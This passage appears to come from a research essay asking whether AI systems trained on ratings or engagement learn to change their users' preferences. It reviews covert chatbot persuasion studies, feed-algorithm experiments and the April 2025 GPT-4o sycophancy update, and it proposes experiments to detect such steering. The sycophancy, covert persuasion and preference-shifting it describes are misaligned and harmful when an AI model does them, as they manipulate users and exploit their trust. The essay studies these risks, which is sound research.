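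- One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally.
- Another used an unmodified chatbot.
- The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 SD, or 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 SD, or 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise argues that the persuasion seen in studies has not appeared in the real world.

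This is reassuring about covert persuasion on a topic chosen in advance, but less so about training on feedback. The covert chatbot had instructions to argue against one opinion and could do so only when the subject came up. Training on ratings isn't limited to one subject. It can reinforce any change in users that raises ratings, including changes that matter in every conversation, such as how much reassurance a user expects.

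Chatbots may also change opinions without being told to. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), voice conversations with a chatbot that wasn't steering users toward either side still moved opinions by 0.37 points on a scale from −5 to 5, compared with 0.96 points for a chatbot that argued for a position in the same direction. But *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found no detectable effect from chatbots that only provided information, while chatbots told to argue for a side did persuade people.

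### Opinions and tastes

These experiments mostly measure political opinions. Such opinions are part of θ, but an influence incentive requires a change in how people respond to the system, such as which posts they click on or which answers they rate highly. Someone could become more conservative and still click on the same mix of posts.

The accounts that X users followed come closest to measuring taste, because following an account is a choice about what to see. But a user may keep following an account only because unfollowing it takes effort. The additional followed accounts also change what the user sees, even if their taste stays the same.

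A similar problem affects *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), a controlled experiment. People may consume more extreme content because these rankings show them more of it, without having come to like it more.

Changes in opinion are also an unreliable guide to behavior. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on what people did, but Hackenburg and colleagues point out that effects on attitudes and on behavior can be uncorrelated. In their own fundraising experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking with an AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking with a canvasser raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

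The evidence for the mildest claim is therefore strong for opinions and weaker for tastes. To test for a change in taste, researchers would have to show the same items to people who had used different feeds.

### Do changed or flattered users give higher reward?

The feed experiments measured both opinions and engagement, but they can't show that one caused the other. Switching on X's algorithm made people more conservative and more engaged. But the algorithm picks posts it predicts will be engaging, so engagement would probably have risen even if nobody's opinions had changed.

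Participants in Stray and colleagues' experiment became slightly less polarized. They spent 0.32 minutes more per day on X, but 0.37 minutes less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit. This doesn't support the idea that polarized users are always worth more to a platform, but it doesn't refute it either, because seeing different posts could itself have changed how long people stayed. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences, so a platform that optimized for survey ratings might have rejected changes that reduced polarization.

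For chatbots, there is better evidence that agreeable answers earn higher ratings. Sharma and colleagues analyzed existing human comparisons between answers and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views (cited in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*).

Persuasive chatbots can get good ratings too. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants found the AI systems more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. The participants were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Their feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Training a chatbot on ratings from people like these would do little to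 keep it from persuading them with falsehoods.

Someone who already likes flattery can rate it highly, and people can enjoy a persuasive conversation for reasons unrelated to persuasion. To show that changing θ raises the reward, researchers would need to find that influenced people rate *later* answers more highly than they otherwise would have.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that annotators under prolonged strain, for example from reading distressing material, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation, and that this change could affect training. If a fraction f of judgments come from annotators in this state, and the state raises the probability that they prefer the comforting answer by δ, the overall probability rises by fδ. For example, if f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, a comforting answer that would otherwise win 50% of the time wins 53%. Under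 the usual formula for reward models, its score rises by about 0.12 relative to the other answer.

Training can magnify this small difference. Developers often penalize a chatbot for moving away from its starting model. If the penalty has strength λ, the best policy multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by e^(0.12/λ). With λ = 0.1, if the two answers start out equally likely, the comforting one ends up with a probability of 77%.

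This is still a hypothesis. The paper sets out an audit plan but has no data on whether annotators' judgments shift with exposure, and testing that directly would require companies' private records. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, not from comparing chatbot answers. Because the proposed cause is the annotators' working conditions, confirming the hypothesis would show that ratings depend on the annotators' state, which can change, but not that a chatbot gains by changing it.

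### The GPT-4o update

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a well-documented case of sycophancy in a deployed chatbot. GPT-4o was then running in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI published a short account of the problem on April 29 and a longer one on May 2.

According to the longer account, OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including the new reward signal from users' ratings and better use of memory and newer data. In its early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thought user feedback had probably amplified the problem, since such feedback can favor agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it generally did.

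OpenAI's checks before release didn't catch the problem. Automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests used for release decisions measured sycophancy. With only some expert testers' doubts to weigh against favorable A/B tests, OpenAI went ahead with the release.

OpenAI began the release on April 24 and completed it the next day. By Sunday, April 27, it had concluded that the model's behavior was unacceptable. The model's responses flattered people, but they also fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about mental health and emotional dependence. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

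This is good evidence that a company can train a chatbot partly on real users' ratings, get favorable A/B test results, and release a model that flatters people, but not that the model changed what people wanted. Someone who already enjoys agreement can reward it immediately, so training with θ held fixed might well have produced the same behavior. Neither account reports measuring whether users' preferences changed, and the full release lasted only a few days.

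Even the role of the ratings is uncertain, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not report training the same model without the new ratings signal. Most likely, the update catered to existing preferences, and the ratings were one of several causes.

In its shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Like YouTube's move to longer horizons, this change should discourage tricks that users later resent, but it could reward a chatbot for making users easier to satisfy. OpenAI's later promises to test for sycophancy and to block releases over bad behavior don't have this drawback.

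### Training for long-term engagement

Recommender companies such as YouTube have published more about training with long horizons. But the gains they report are in measures such as watch time, which can rise because a system matches users' tastes better or because it changes those tastes.

These systems may not exploit very slow changes in users. Stray and colleagues cite industry research from 2019 suggesting that users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm. A recommender that counts rewards over ten hours would receive little reward for a change that slow, and a two-week A/B test would capture only its beginning. Faster changes could still affect training, and a company that selects versions using metrics over several months could also favor versions that cause slow changes.

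Evidence that a system changed its users doesn't establish why it did so. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional media, and users who switched to it became more conservative. The system may have promoted those posts because it predicted that people would engage with them, or because of other choices by the company. Gauthier and colleagues note that Twitter's algorithm already favored right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the platform. Either explanation could be true even if the system gained nothing from changing people's opinions.

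### Separating steering from side effects

No one can hold a real person's θ fixed during training, but a company could try to stop changes in θ from affecting what a recommender learns. It could train two versions that are otherwise the same:

- Version A gets credit for all clicks over three months.
- Version B has the same horizon but gets credit only for the clicks it would receive if users' tastes had developed as they do in a comparison group using a chronological feed.

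The company would randomly assign new users to version A, version B or the chronological feed. After three months, it would show everyone the same items and compare their clicks. These invented click rates on sensational items show how to interpret the results:

| Chronological feed | Version B | Version A | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 30% | No sign of a lasting change in taste |
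| 30% | 40% | 40% | A side effect of recommendation |
| 30% | 40% | 55% | A 10-point side effect, plus 15 points from crediting version A for changed tastes |

The last result would support the strongest claim if version A's users also clicked more in total because their tastes had changed. If they clicked more on sensational items but less on everything else, the change in their tastes might not have raised the reward.

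Two versions could also differ by chance, so the company would have to train each one many times and give every trained copy its own group of users. Ten copies of each version would provide only 20 independent observations of what training selects, even with millions of users. The company would need to test users who had quit as well. Otherwise, version A could appear to change tastes when it had only driven away users who disliked sensational items.

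If version B's estimate of how tastes would have developed picks up changes that version B itself caused, the experiment will underestimate steering.

To test a chatbot, a company could train version A on regular users' ratings and version B on newcomers' ratings of answers in the same conversations. Version B would not be rewarded for changing a user in one conversation so that they rated the next one more highly. Both versions could still learn to flatter people who already like flattery, so a difference between them would be better evidence of changed preferences than the GPT-4o episode is. The company would first have to check that newcomers and regular users rate answers similarly when neither group has used the chatbot being tested.

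Outside researchers could try a small version of the feed experiment with a browser extension, but training many recommenders would probably require far more people than the 9,386 in Stray and colleagues' study. Because the experiment would reward version A for changing its users, participants would have to consent in advance, and knowing about the reward might make them harder to influence.
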